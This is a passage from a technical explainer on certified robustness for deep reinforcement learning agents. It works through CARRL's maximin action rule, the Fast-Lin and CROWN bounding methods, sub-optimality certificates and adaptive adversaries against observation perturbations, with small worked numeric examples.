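The first term is the amount by which uncertainty lowers the bound. Suppose the coefficients are 2 and −1 and the allowances are 0.1 and 0.3, so the products have sizes 0.2 and 0.3. If the ball is a box ($p = \infty$, $q = 1$), both components can be wrong by their full allowance in the harmful direction, and the reduction is $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$. If the components share an allowance under the $\ell_1$ norm ($p = 1$, $q = \infty$), the worst case puts all the error in the component with the larger product, and the reduction is 0.3. For $p = 2$, the reduction is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.36$.

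The original Fast-Lin uses one number $\epsilon$ for every input component. Lütjens and colleagues derived a version with a separate $\epsilon$ for each component, so a component that the agent knows exactly does not lower the bound. Their 2019 paper uses $Q_L$ for this certified bound, whereas Everett and colleagues use it only for the exact minimum.

CARRL uses the chosen norm only in the final formula. Everett and colleagues start from the box $s_{\text{adv}} \pm \epsilon_{\text{rob}}$ whatever the value of $p$, and they acknowledge that this can classify units too cautiously. For example, the unit $z = 2s_1 - s_2 - 0.6$ is undecided over the box, where $z$ can be as low as −0.1. Under the $\ell_1$ norm with the same allowances, $z$ stays between 0.1 and 0.7, so the unit is always active and could have been treated exactly.

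The same procedure gives an upper bound $Q_u$ if we swap the two lines and add the norm instead of subtracting it. CARRL chooses actions without $Q_u$, but the sub-optimality certificate requires it.

### The CARRL rule

With one lower bound per action, the agent takes the action

$$a_{\text{CARRL}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{a_j} \; Q_l(s_{\text{adv}}, a_j).$$

At each decision, the agent carries out the following steps.

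```
Given: observation s_adv, allowance eps_rob, norm p, trained weights W and b

For each hidden layer k = 1, ..., m-1:
    find limits l, u on the input of every unit in layer k
        (treat layer k as an output and use the bounds on earlier layers)
    for each unit in layer k, set its entry in D(k):
        1            if l >= 0        (active)
        0            if u <= 0        (inactive)
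        u / (u - l)  otherwise        (undecided)

For each action a_j:
    A     = row j of W(m)
    Gamma = entry j of b(m)
    for k = m-1 down to 1:
        A     = A * D(k)
        Gamma = Gamma + A * b(k)
        for each undecided unit r in layer k with A[r] < 0:
            Gamma = Gamma - A[r] * l[r]
        A     = A * W(k)
    Q_l[j] = A * s_adv + Gamma - norm_q(eps_rob o A)

Take the action with the largest Q_l
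```

The symbol `o` stands for component-by-component multiplication.

Weng and colleagues use the bounds to check whether a classifier scores one class above another at every point of the ball. They subtract one row of output weights from the other and bound the difference between the two scores, which gives a tighter result than bounding each score separately. CARRL bounds each action's Q-value separately because maximin compares the actions' worst cases, which may occur in different states.

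### The bounds in the two-action example

The example network has a single hidden unit with $z = s$, and its Q-values are $2 - 3\,\text{ReLU}(s)$ and $1 + \text{ReLU}(s)$. With an observation of −0.5 and an allowance of 1, the ball runs from −1.5 to 0.5. The unit is therefore undecided, and the lines that bound its ReLU from above and below both have slope $0.5/2 = 0.25$.

Action 1 has a negative weight on the unit and needs the upper line, $0.25(s + 1.5)$. Its lower bound as a function of $s$ is

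$$2 - 3 \times 0.25\,(s + 1.5) = 0.875 - 0.75s,$$

so $A = -0.75$ and $\Gamma = 0.875$. The formula gives

$$Q_l(-0.5,\, 1) = -0.75 + (-0.75)(-0.5) + 0.875 = 0.5.$$

This is the exact worst-case value because the upper line touches the ReLU at $s = 0.5$, where action 1's Q-value is lowest.

Action 2 has a positive weight and needs the lower line, so $A = 0.25$ and $\Gamma = 1$:

$$Q_l(-0.5,\, 2) = -0.25 + 0.25 \times (-0.5) + 1 = 0.625.$$

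The exact value is 1. The bound is too low by 0.375 because its minimum lies at $s = -1.5$, where the lower line allows a negative output. Since 0.625 is more than 0.5, CARRL still takes action 2, which is also the robust-optimal action.

At an allowance of 0.9, the two methods give different actions. The ball runs from −1.4 to 0.4 and the slope is $0.4/1.8 \approx 0.222$. The bound for action 1 is again exact, at 0.8. The bound for action 2 is $1 - 0.222 \times 1.4 \approx 0.689$, so CARRL takes action 1. The guarantee for action 1 is still correct, but action 2 has a higher worst-case value of 1.

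Once the allowance $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.5, the two bounds are

$$Q_l(-0.5,\, 1) = 3.5 - 3\epsilon, \qquad Q_l(-0.5,\, 2) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2 - 0.25}{2\epsilon}.$$

They are equal when $\epsilon^2 - \epsilon + 0.05 = 0$, which in this range means $\epsilon \approx 0.947$. The robust-optimal action changes at 0.833, so CARRL chooses the wrong action for every allowance between 0.833 and 0.947. The loose bound makes the agent keep the greedy action at allowances where it should switch. If the loose bound had belonged to the greedy action, the agent would have switched at too small an allowance.

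### A better lower line

The upper line cannot be improved, but the lower one can, because any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 never rises above the graph of a ReLU. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, a few months after Fast-Lin. CROWN lets the two lines have different slopes and picks them separately for each unit. Fast-Lin is the special case in which the slopes are equal.

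A sensible choice of the lower slope $\alpha$ minimises the area between the line and the graph. This area is $\alpha l^2/2$ to the left of zero and $(1-\alpha)u^2/2$ to the right. The total is linear in $\alpha$, so the best slope is 0 if the interval extends further below zero than above, and 1 if it extends further above.

The observation in the two-action example is negative, so the interval always extends further below zero than above it. The lower line therefore has slope 0, and the bound for action 2 is 1 at every allowance. Both bounds are now exact, so no allowance leads to a wrong choice. At an allowance of 0.9, for example, the agent compares 0.8 with 1 and takes action 2.

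In tests on image classifiers, CROWN certified perturbations up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did. It also handles activation functions that aren't piecewise linear, such as tanh and the sigmoid. CROWN needs some extra computation because its bounding lines can have different slopes, in which case the lower and upper bounds of an output each need their own chain of matrix products. When the lines are parallel, both bounds share the same coefficients $A^{(0)}$, so one chain is enough. Zhang and colleagues still describe CROWN's running time as comparable to Fast-Lin's. Everett and colleagues call using CROWN in CARRL a minor change, which they left for future work.

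Area is only a rule of thumb, however, because the best slope for one unit depends on what the other units do. Suppose an action has the Q-value

$$Q(s) = 1 + \text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(s + 0.5)$$

and the ball again runs from −1.5 to 0.5. The true minimum is 0.5, which the function takes at zero and everywhere above it. Both units are undecided. The second has a negative weight, so its upper line, $0.5(s + 1.5)$, enters the bound. With slope $\alpha$ for the first unit's lower line, the bound as a function of the state is

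$$1 + \alpha s - 0.5(s + 1.5) = 0.25 + (\alpha - 0.5)\,s.$$

Fast-Lin's slope of 0.25 gives a minimum of 0.125. CROWN's area rule selects a slope of 0 and gives a worse minimum of 0. The best slope is 0.5, which cancels the dependence on $s$ and gives 0.25. Finding the best slope requires a separate search for each action, which takes many passes through the network when it has many undecided units.

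### Interval arithmetic and linear programming

Interval arithmetic needs the least computation and uses no lines. It records only the lowest and highest output of each unit and combines these extremes in the next layer. The result is exact in the two-action example because there is only one hidden unit. In the function with two units, the first has an output between 0 and 0.5 and the second between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound of $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. This bound combines the first unit's minimum with the second's maximum, but the second reaches its maximum only at $s = 0.5$, where the first outputs 0.5. Linear bounds keep track of how both units depend on the same state, but interval arithmetic loses that information at every layer, so its error tends to grow with depth.

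Weng and colleagues also propose Fast-Lip, a method that bounds how steeply the network's output can change within the ball. Applied to a Q-value, it would subtract the allowance times that bound from the value at the observation. At an allowance of 1, this gives $2 - 3 = -1$ for action 1 and $1 - 1 = 0$ for action 2, much lower than Fast-Lin's 0.5 and 0.625. The results are lower because Fast-Lip applies the steepest slope over the whole distance from the observation to the edge of the ball, although both Q-values are flat for half of it. For image classifiers, Fast-Lip sometimes did better than Fast-Lin under the $\ell_1$ norm.

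Linear programming is slower and tighter. Instead of choosing one lower line for an undecided unit, it keeps two at once: the output must be at least zero and at least $z$. Together with the upper line they form a triangle around the graph. A solver then minimises the Q-value over all states and all unit outputs that satisfy these conditions. For the function with two units the result is 0.25, the same as the best single slope. If $Q_{LP}$ is the value that the solver finds, then

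$$Q(s_{\text{adv}}, a_j) \ge Q_L(s_{\text{adv}}, a_j) \ge Q_{LP}(s_{\text{adv}}, a_j) \ge Q_l(s_{\text{adv}}, a_j).$$

A gap remains between 0.25 and the true minimum of 0.5 because the triangle includes outputs that the ReLU never produces. At $s = 0$, the second unit outputs 0.5, but the triangle allows 0.75.

Weng and colleagues measured how much tightness is lost at each step of this chain. For networks that classify images of handwritten digits, they computed the largest perturbation size at which each method could certify that the classification would not change. On small networks with two layers of 20 units, Fast-Lin certified an average size of 0.0309 per pixel and linear programming 0.0319, while Reluplex found the exact limit to be 0.0777. Most of the looseness therefore came from enclosing the ReLUs in triangles, and very little from Fast-Lin's use of single lines. On networks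 with 1,024 units per layer, which were too large for exact results, Fast-Lin certified sizes about 9% smaller than linear programming did. Bounds on Q-values use the same lines and triangles, but these results are perturbation sizes for classifiers, so they do not measure how far a certified Q-value falls below the worst-case value.

In the collision-avoidance test, an agent using the tighter bounds from linear programming chose the same action as CARRL almost every time at small allowances.

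### Branch and bound

Cutting the ball into pieces closes the gap that remains after linear programming. For the function with two units, a single cut at zero is enough. To the left of the cut, the first unit is inactive and the second has an input between −1 and 0.5, so its upper line has a slope of one third and the Q-value has a lower bound of 0.5. To the right, both units are active and the function is constant at 0.5. The lower of the two bounds is valid for the whole ball. Here both are 0.5, and the function equals 0.5 on the right, so the minimum is exactly 0.5.

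Branch and bound repeats this step. It keeps a list of pieces of the ball, each with a certified lower bound on the Q-value. The lowest of these is a lower bound for the whole ball, and the Q-value at any sampled state in the ball is an upper bound on the true minimum. The algorithm splits the pieces with the lowest bounds until the upper and lower bounds meet or time runs out. It can safely stop early because the lowest bound on the list is always valid.

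A CARRL agent would not have to keep cutting the ball until the minimum is exact, because it only has to determine which action has the higher minimum. At an allowance of 0.9 in the two-action example, the value of action 1 at $s = 0.4$ is 0.8, so its worst-case value is at most 0.8. The agent can choose action 2 as soon as that action's lower bound exceeds 0.8. Fast-Lin's bound for action 2 rises from 0.689 to 0.778 if the ball is cut in half, and to 0.956 if the right-hand half is cut in half again, so two cuts are enough to correct the choice.

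In *Neural Network Verification in Control*, Everett describes a strategy for choosing which piece of the ball to cut next. It runs the network on random states from the ball to estimate the range of outputs, then always cuts the piece whose certified range extends furthest beyond this sampled range. Pieces whose certified range already lies within the sampled range need no further cutting.

Cutting works best when few components are uncertain. Halving the range of every uncertain component once gives $2^n$ pieces for $n$ such components. That is 4 pieces for a pedestrian's position on the ground, 16 for the four components of CartPole, and $2^{28{,}224}$ for an Atari observation. For networks with many inputs, a solver can instead branch on undecided units, treating each first as active and then as inactive. Reluplex does this when necessary, and mixed-integer programming encodes the same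 choice as a variable that is either 0 or 1. Both can give exact answers, but in the worst case the number of branches doubles with every undecided unit. The later verifier α,β-CROWN also branches on units, and it optimises the lower slopes instead of fixing them by a rule.

The table compares the methods on the two functions at an allowance of 1. The computation figures come from Weng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, except the one for interval arithmetic, which follows from the number of steps.

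| Method | Bound for action 2 (exact: 1) | Bound for the two-unit function (exact: 0.5) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 0 | about two ordinary passes through the network |
| Fast-Lin | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.16 s per image (two layers, 1,024 units each) |
| CROWN, slope chosen by area | 1 | 0 | comparable to Fast-Lin |
| Linear programming | 1 | 0.25 | 20.8 s per image (same network as Fast-Lin) |
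| Branch and bound | 1 | 0.5 | up to hours per input (Reluplex, 300 hidden units) |

On large networks, the methods usually rank in this order, from loosest to tightest. Only part of the order always holds. Linear programming is never looser than Fast-Lin or CROWN when all three start from the same limits on the hidden units, and branch and bound is exact if it runs to completion.

### Time per decision

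Everett and colleagues timed CARRL on one desktop processor, an Intel i7-6700K. In CartPole, a pass through the network that included computing the bounds took 0.68 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.24 for the plain DQN. In collision avoidance it took 1.85 milliseconds, compared with 0.30. The program computed the bounds for all actions (two in CartPole and 11 in collision avoidance) in parallel. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second has 20 milliseconds for each, so the average times fit easily. But the collision-avoidance time varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.62 milliseconds, and a controller with a fixed deadline has to allow for its slowest decision.

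These networks are tiny compared with those that process images. Fast-Lin takes 0.16 seconds on a network with two layers of 1,024 units, which is eight times a 20-millisecond deadline. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CARRL, because Weng and colleagues compute the bounds at several perturbation sizes to find the largest they can certify, while CARRL computes them once at a fixed allowance. Linear programming takes 20.8 seconds on a network of this size, which is far too slow to run at each step, and Weng and colleagues found it infeasible above 4,000 units.

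Everett and colleagues expect CARRL to run in real time on larger problems because Fast-Lin's running time grows linearly with network size and a version for graphics processors is faster. The published times cast some doubt on the linear growth. Adding a third layer of 1,024 units roughly doubled the number of weights but increased Fast-Lin's time sevenfold, from 0.16 to 1.12 seconds. An ordinary pass through the network multiplies each weight matrix by one vector, but Fast-Lin has to multiply whole matrices together to find limits for every unit in a deeper hidden layer, which takes far more computation when the layers are wide.

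## What the guarantee on a single decision says and assumes

Everett and colleagues prove three claims about the agent's choice: the rule rejects certain bad actions, CARRL takes the robust-optimal action under certain conditions, and the agent can compute a limit on how much Q-value its choice gives up. These claims are needed because a lower bound on each action's Q-value does not by itself show that the agent chose well.

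### Rejecting a bad action

Suppose that action $a'$ has a Q-value of at most $q'$ in at least one state of the ball, while another action $a''$ has a Q-value above $q'$ in every state. Then the robust-optimal action is not $a'$. The proof takes one line:

$$Q_L(s_{\text{adv}}, a') \le q' < Q_L(s_{\text{adv}}, a'').$$

The greedy rule lacks this protection because it compares the actions only at the observation. In the two-action example with an allowance of 0.9, action 1 is worth 0.8 in state 0.4, and action 2 is worth at least 1 in every state. With $q' = 0.9$, the claim therefore rules out action 1, which the greedy agent takes because it is worth 1 more than action 2 at the observation. The claim does not require action 2 to be worth more than action 1 in every state.

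The claim adds little to the definition of maximin. Any action without the highest worst-case value meets the conditions, so the claim mainly describes the kind of mistake the rule avoids.

CARRL needs a stronger condition on the better action, because the agent has only certified bounds. If $Q_l(s_{\text{adv}}, a'')$ exceeds $q'$, then

$$Q_l(s_{\text{adv}}, a') \le Q_L(s_{\text{adv}}, a') \le q' < Q_l(s_{\text{adv}}, a''),$$

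and CARRL does not take $a'$. At an allowance of 0.9, Fast-Lin's bound for action 2 is only 0.689. The condition fails, and CARRL takes action 1. At an allowance of 1, action 1 is worth 0.5 in state 0.5 and the bound for action 2 is 0.625, so CARRL rejects action 1.

### Matching the robust-optimal action

Everett and colleagues state that CARRL takes the robust-optimal action if $Q_l = g(Q_L)$ for some strictly monotonic function $g$. But $g$ has to be increasing, and a strictly monotonic function can also be decreasing. At an allowance of 0.9, the exact worst-case values are 0.8 and 1, and Fast-Lin's bounds are 0.8 and 0.689. A strictly decreasing function can map the first pair to the second, so the stated condition holds, but CARRL takes the wrong action.

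The function must also be the same for all actions, because bounds that are looser for one action than for another can change how the actions rank. It may differ between observations, because the agent only compares bounds for the same observation.

Exact bounds meet the condition. Fast-Lin's bounds are exact when no ReLU is undecided, because the network is then linear over the whole ball. CARRL already sorts the units into active, inactive and undecided, so the agent can check whether any are undecided without extra computation. In the example, none are undecided for allowances up to 0.5.

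Even when some units are undecided, the agent can often confirm that its choice is robust-optimal. For each other action, it needs to find one state in the ball where that action's Q-value is below the chosen action's certified lower bound. No other action can then have a higher worst-case value. At an allowance of 1, action 1 has a Q-value of 0.5 in state 0.5, which is below action 2's lower bound of 0.625, so the agent can confirm that action 2 is robust-optimal.

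In 2019, Lütjens and colleagues described the action with the highest certified bound as optimal, but they did not prove when it matches the action with the highest exact minimum. They also gave no measure of how much the chosen action could lose.

### The sub-optimality certificate

An agent that knew the true state $s_0$ would take the action $a^{**}$ with the highest Q-value there. CARRL may take another action, and the difference between the two Q-values is its loss. Everett and colleagues prove that

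$$0 \le Q(s_0, a^{**}) - Q(s_0, a_{\text{CARRL}}) \le \max_{a_j} Q_u(s_{\text{adv}}, a_j) - Q_l(s_{\text{adv}}, a_{\text{CARRL}}).$$

The loss cannot be negative, since no action has a higher Q-value in $s_0$ than $a^{**}$. Because the true state $s_0$ lies in the ball, the Q-value of $a^{**}$ in $s_0$ is at most that action's certified upper bound, and therefore at most the highest upper bound of any action. For the same reason, the Q-value of the chosen action is at least its certified lower bound. The loss is therefore at most the highest upper bound minus the chosen action's lower bound, which is the right-hand side. The agent can compute this difference, the sub-optimality certificate, without knowing $s_0$ or $a^{**}$.

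At an allowance of 1 in the two-action example, CARRL takes action 2, whose lower bound is 0.625. Action 1 has a negative weight on the hidden unit, so its upper bound uses the lower line, $0.25s$:

$$Q_u(-0.5, 1) = \max_{-1.5 \le s \le 0.5} (2 - 0.75s) = 3.125.$$

Action 2's upper bound is 1.5, so the certificate is $3.125 - 0.625 = 2.5$. The largest loss that can occur is 1, in states at or below zero, where action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth 1. The certificate's excess over this loss comes entirely from Fast-Lin's lower line. CROWN's lower line gives an upper bound of 2, a lower bound of 1 and a certificate of 1.

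The certificate can overstate the loss even when the bounds are exact. At an allowance of 0.7, action 1 is the better action in every state of the ball, so taking it loses nothing. But its Q-value ranges from 1.4 to 2, and the certificate is 0.6 because it subtracts the lowest value from the highest, even though they occur in different states. The certificate is always at least the gap between the chosen action's upper and lower bounds.

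An agent can avoid this mismatch by bounding the difference between two actions directly. In an appendix on certificates, Zhang and colleagues compute a number $u_{a',a}$ such that

$$Q(s, a') - Q(s, a) \le u_{a',a} \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in the ball.}$$

They use it to check whether the greedy action $a$ can change. It cannot change if the number is zero or less for every other action. The same numbers also limit the loss of any chosen action, because that loss is one of these differences at the true state. The table compares this limit with the certificate for the action that CARRL takes using Fast-Lin.

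| Allowance | Action taken | Largest actual loss | Certificate with Fast-Lin | Certificate with exact bounds | Limit from differences with Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1.11 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.13 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Using differences gives the exact loss in the first two rows but does not help in the last, where the loose lower line affects both methods equally.

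The proof of the certificate holds for any action, so a plain DQN could also compute a certificate for its greedy action. At an allowance of 1, that certificate is $3.125 - 0.5 = 2.625$. CARRL takes the action with the highest lower bound, which also has the smallest certificate, but another action may have a smaller largest possible loss. For example, with exact bounds at an allowance of 0.9, action 2 has a certificate of 1 and action 1 has one of 1.2, but action 2 can lose as much as 1 while action 1 can lose at most 0.6.

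### If the true state lies outside the ball

The certificate requires the true state to lie in the agent's ball. The allowance can exceed the attack size in every component, though this makes the certificate larger. Even when the two sizes are equal, the true state can lie outside the ball if the agent and the attacker use different norms. For example, if the agent assumes a round ball and the attacker can use the whole box, the corners of the box lie outside the ball. With four components, the corners are twice the ball's radius from its center.

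The guarantee does not cover true states outside the ball. At an allowance of 0.7, CARRL takes action 1, with a certified value of at least 1.4 and a certified loss of at most 1.11. But if the true state is 1.0, which is outside the ball, action 1 is worth −1 and action 2 is worth 2, so the loss is 3. States just outside the ball don't get a weaker guarantee, because the bounds do not limit how fast the Q-value falls beyond the edge.

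Everett and colleagues note that full robustness to normally distributed sensor noise would require an infinite allowance. In the example, the worst-case value of action 1 would then be minus infinity, and the agent would take action 2 whatever it observed. They use an allowance of two standard deviations instead, so the certificate applies 95% of the time. When the error exceeds the allowance, the loss can be any size, so the certificate does not limit the average loss.

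With four independent components, covering all the errors together 95% of the time requires allowing for errors of up to about 2.49 standard deviations in each. A ball with a radius of 3.08 standard deviations gives the same coverage with about 28% less volume. Both figures assume that the errors are normal and centred on the true value. A sensor with a constant bias can leave the true state outside the ball on most steps, and an attacker's errors do not come from the sensor's distribution.

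### Errors in the Q-values

The certificate compares two outputs of the network, and these may differ from the true expected rewards. Everett and colleagues prove their claims on the assumption that training has produced the optimal Q-values, $Q^*$, and acknowledge that real training does not achieve this exactly. They suggest a simple model of the error, in which the network is wrong by at most $\alpha$ for every state and action:

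$$|Q(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)| \le \alpha.$$

Every lower bound then falls by $\alpha$ and every upper bound rises by $\alpha$. The certificate widens by $2\alpha$, from 2.5 to 2.9 when $\alpha = 0.2$. The chosen action stays the same, because subtracting the same number from all the lower bounds does not change their order.

If the error limit differs between actions, the choice can change. At an allowance of 1, the lower bounds are 0.5 for action 1 and 0.625 for action 2. If the network is exact for action 1 but may be wrong by 0.2 for action 2, the corrected bounds are 0.5 and 0.425, and the agent should take action 1 rather than action 2. A single $\alpha$ hides this difference between actions because it must be as large as the worst error of any action, including actions the agent seldom tried in training.

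A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows $\alpha$ for a real task. Training compares the network's Q-values with its own Q-values for later states, so a small training error only shows that they are consistent with each other. Even if the compared values differed by at most $\delta$ in every state, the true error could be as large as $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. Training also makes this comparison only in the states it visits, and Lütjens and colleagues warn that a large ball can contain states far from the training data.

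Even with perfect Q-values, a certified lower bound of 0.625 does not guarantee that the agent will collect 0.625, because a Q-value is an average return that assumes good actions from the next step on. If false observations continue, later decisions can lose value too, and these losses add up.

### An attacker who knows the rule

Everett and colleagues describe an attacker who expects the agent to be greedy. An adaptive attacker knows that the agent uses CARRL and attacks that rule. *CROP* (2021), which develops certificates for Q-learning, adopts Kerckhoffs's principle, under which designers judge a defence as if the attacker knew how it works. The guarantee on a single decision meets this standard because its proof uses only the fact that the true state lies in the ball, however the attacker chose the observation.

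But the attacker still decides which observation the agent receives, and so which action its caution triggers. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, treat this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy $\pi$ and the attacker then finds the best response:

$$\operatorname{argmin}_{s_{\text{adv}} \in \mathcal{B}(s_0)} \; Q(s_0, \pi(s_{\text{adv}})).$$

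The attacker minimises the chosen action's value in the true state, not in the reported one. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier attack on agents with continuous actions used the value in the reported state, and that correcting this made the attack more successful.

In the two-action example, suppose the attack size and the allowance are both 0.9 and the agent uses exact worst-case values. It then takes action 1 only when it observes a state below −0.567, whereas a greedy agent does so below 0.25. Suppose the true state is −1, where action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth 1, and the attacker reports −0.1. The agent has to allow for states up to 0.8, where action 1 is worth −0.4, so it takes action 2 and gets 1 less than it would have from action 1. A greedy agent would have taken action 1, because the attacker cannot report a state above −0.1, which is below the greedy agent's threshold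 of 0.25.

The state that determines the agent's choice, 0.8, is 1.8 away from the true state, which is twice the allowance $\epsilon$. Sun and Zheng point out that this is the greatest possible distance, because the attacker can move the observation by up to $\epsilon$ and the worst-case state can lie up to $\epsilon$ beyond the observation.

Maximin still protects the agent against the largest losses. The table shows what the best attack on each rule can achieve in the example.

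| | Greedy rule | Maximin rule |
|---|---|---|
| True states in which an attack can force action 2 although action 1 is better | −0.65 to 0.25 | −1.467 to 0.25 |
| Largest loss there | 1 | 1 |
| True states in which an attack can force action 1 although action 2 is better | 0.25 to 1.15 | 0.25 to 0.333 |
| Largest loss there | 3.6 | 0.33 |

The maximin agent avoids the loss of 3.6, but the attacker can impose the loss of 1 in a range of states nearly twice as wide. In the part of that range between −0.567 and 0.25, the agent takes action 2 even without an attack.

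If no Q-value changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the distance of $2\epsilon$ limits the loss at one decision to $2\epsilon L$. Sun and Zheng use this limit in a longer proof. It gives no reason to prefer maximin, because it also holds for the greedy rule. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can overstate the chosen action's Q-value and understate the best action's, each by at most $\epsilon L$. In the example, the limit is 5.4 for both rules, while their largest losses are 1 and 3.6.

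An attacker has fewer ways to mislead the agent if the agent also uses earlier observations. In Sun and Zheng's method, the agent keeps a set of possible true states. After each action, it works out which states it could have reached from that set and keeps only those that also lie in the ball around the new observation. Suppose the agent in the example had previously observed −1.5, which put the true state between −2.4 and −0.6. If the state can move by at most 0.2 per step, it must now lie between −2.6 and −0.4. The false observation of −0.1 allows states from −1.0 to 0.8. Only states from −1.0 to −0.4 fit both ranges, so the agent correctly takes action 1. The true state always remains in the set if the agent knows which moves are possible. In larger tasks, the method estimates the set with a neural network and loses this guarantee.

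Sun and Zheng also tested maximin without this extra information. In a grid world, under an attack aimed at the agent's actual policy, maximin alone scored −71, about as badly as a plain DQN (−53), while maximin with the narrowed set scored 176. In Pong, under a strong trained attacker, maximin alone scored −21, the lowest possible result. It scored 19.3 when a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, first cleaned the observation. These tests are only indirect evidence about CARRL, because the maximin agent took its minimum over random samples from the ball instead of using certified bounds, and its network had been trained for the narrowed sets.

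### The meaning of "certified"

Everett and colleagues take the term "certificate" from optimisation, where it means information that lets an algorithm measure the quality of its own solution. "Certified" here does not have its ordinary meaning of approved as safe by an authority. CARRL is "robust" because it considers the worst case over the ball, and "certifiably robust" because it also returns the sub-optimality certificate. A decision counts as certified however large its certificate is. In their collision-avoidance task, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and a collision gives −0.25, so real returns lie between −0.25 and 1. A certificate of 1.25 or more therefore gives the designer no information in that task.

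"Verified robust" means something different. Everett and colleagues use it for a decision that passes the robustness check. A verification method is sound if every answer it gives is correct, and complete if it also always gives an answer. Fast methods are usually sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unsure". Everett distinguishes this yes-or-no problem from reachability analysis, which finds the set of possible outputs. CARRL's bounds on each Q-value are a form of reachability analysis. At an allowance of 0.7 in the two-action example, the greedy decision is verified robust, although its certificate with Fast-Lin is 1.11. At an allowance of 1, CARRL's decision has a certificate of 2.5 but is not verified robust, because the best action changes within the ball.

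Other researchers use the word "certificate" for other guarantees. Zhang and colleagues count an action as certified if no allowed perturbation can change it, and report the share of such actions during play. In Pong, this share was zero both for a plain DQN, which lost every point under attack, and for one of their specially trained agents, which won every point under the same attack. A missing certificate therefore does not show that an agent is fragile. *CROP* certifies both single actions and the total reward of an episode, so a reader has to check which one a claim of certified robustness refers to.

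Everett and colleagues also distinguish their method from "certifiably correct" algorithms in robot perception. Those algorithms look for the best answer to a problem that a slower method could solve exactly, and the certificate measures how far their answer may be from the best one. CARRL has no exact answer to approach because the observation does not reveal the true state, so an agent with exact bounds and unlimited time can still lose 1 at an allowance of 1.

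## From one decision to a whole episode

Q-values assume good actions at every later step, but an attacker who can falsify one observation can usually falsify the next one too. An agent with perfect Q-values may then collect less than its certified lower bounds, even though the bounds are correct.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One road gives a reward of 6. The other leads to a junction, where the robot arrives in state L or R with equal probability. Turning left earns 10 in L and nothing in R, and turning right does the reverse, so the second road is worth 10 with correct observations. The attacker cannot change the observation at the fork but can make L and R look like each other. At the fork, the ball contains a single state, so the worst-case values are 6 and 10, and the robust agent takes the second road with a sub-optimality certificate of zero. At the junction, both turns have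 a worst-case value of 0. If the agent breaks ties by turning left, it earns 10 half the time and averages 5. A greedy agent would earn nothing, because the attacker would always show it the wrong state. If the attacker always reports L, no agent can expect more than 5 on this road, so the first road was the better choice.

### Adding up the certificates

The losses at single decisions add up to the loss over an episode, which gives a bound on total reward. The derivation below goes beyond what Everett and colleagues prove. It starts from Kakade and Langford's 2002 performance-difference identity.

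Let $Q^*$ be the true optimal Q-values and $V^*(s)$ the highest of them in state $s$. The agent takes action $a_t$ in the true state $s_t$, whatever it observed there. Its expected shortfall against an optimal agent with correct observations is

$$V^*(s_0) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

To check this, we can replace $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ on the right by $r_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$, which has the same expectation. The later $V^*$ terms then cancel in pairs, leaving only $V^*(s_0)$ and the rewards. The identity holds however the attacker chooses the observations, because the next state depends only on the true state and the action.

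Each term in the inner brackets is the loss at one decision. If the network's Q-values equal $Q^*$ and the true state lies in the ball at every step, that loss is at most the certificate $c_t$ that the agent computes at that step. With $c$ as the largest certificate,

$$\text{expected shortfall} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the robot at the fork, the certificates are 0 and 10, so the bound is 10, and the actual shortfall is 5.

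In long tasks, the bound is rarely useful. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total value is at most 100, and the bound is $100c$. A certificate of 1 or more at every step is therefore uninformative, because the loss can't exceed 100 anyway. A healthy state in such a task has a Q-value near 100, so the certificate has to be smaller than 1% of the Q-value to be useful. A certificate of 0.1 at every step would limit the loss to at most 10.

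The agent can tighten the sum by bounding the differences between actions directly. The loss is zero on every step where this method shows that the chosen action is best throughout the ball. If only one step in twenty is doubtful and the loss there is at most 1, the total is about 5 instead of 100.

Errors in the network add up in the same way. If every Q-value may be wrong by $\alpha$, each certificate grows by $2\alpha$ and their sum by $200\alpha$. When the two sides of the training equation differ by $\delta$, the Q-values can be wrong by as much as $100\delta$, which can add as much as $20{,}000\delta$ to the bound.

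Each certificate also becomes available only when the agent reaches that step. A guarantee before deployment requires a limit on the certificate in every state an attacker could steer the agent into.

### The state-adversarial decision process

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues formalised repeated attacks on observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions, rewards and random transitions, plus a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is $s$. The attacker picks one by a fixed rule that depends only on $s$.

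Let $\pi(a \mid s')$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ on observing $s'$. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the expected return under the strongest attack satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{s' \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s') \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \tilde V(s_{\text{next}}) \mid s, a \,\right].$$

The attacker chooses the observation, the agent responds to it, and the reward and next state follow from the true state. The $\tilde V$ on the right includes the damage from later attacks, which an ordinary Q-value does not. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess leads to the correct values.

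The attacker faces an ordinary decision problem. It sees the true state, its possible actions are the observations in $B(s)$, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Standard reinforcement learning can therefore train an attacker against a trained agent, as Belaire and colleagues did in their tests.

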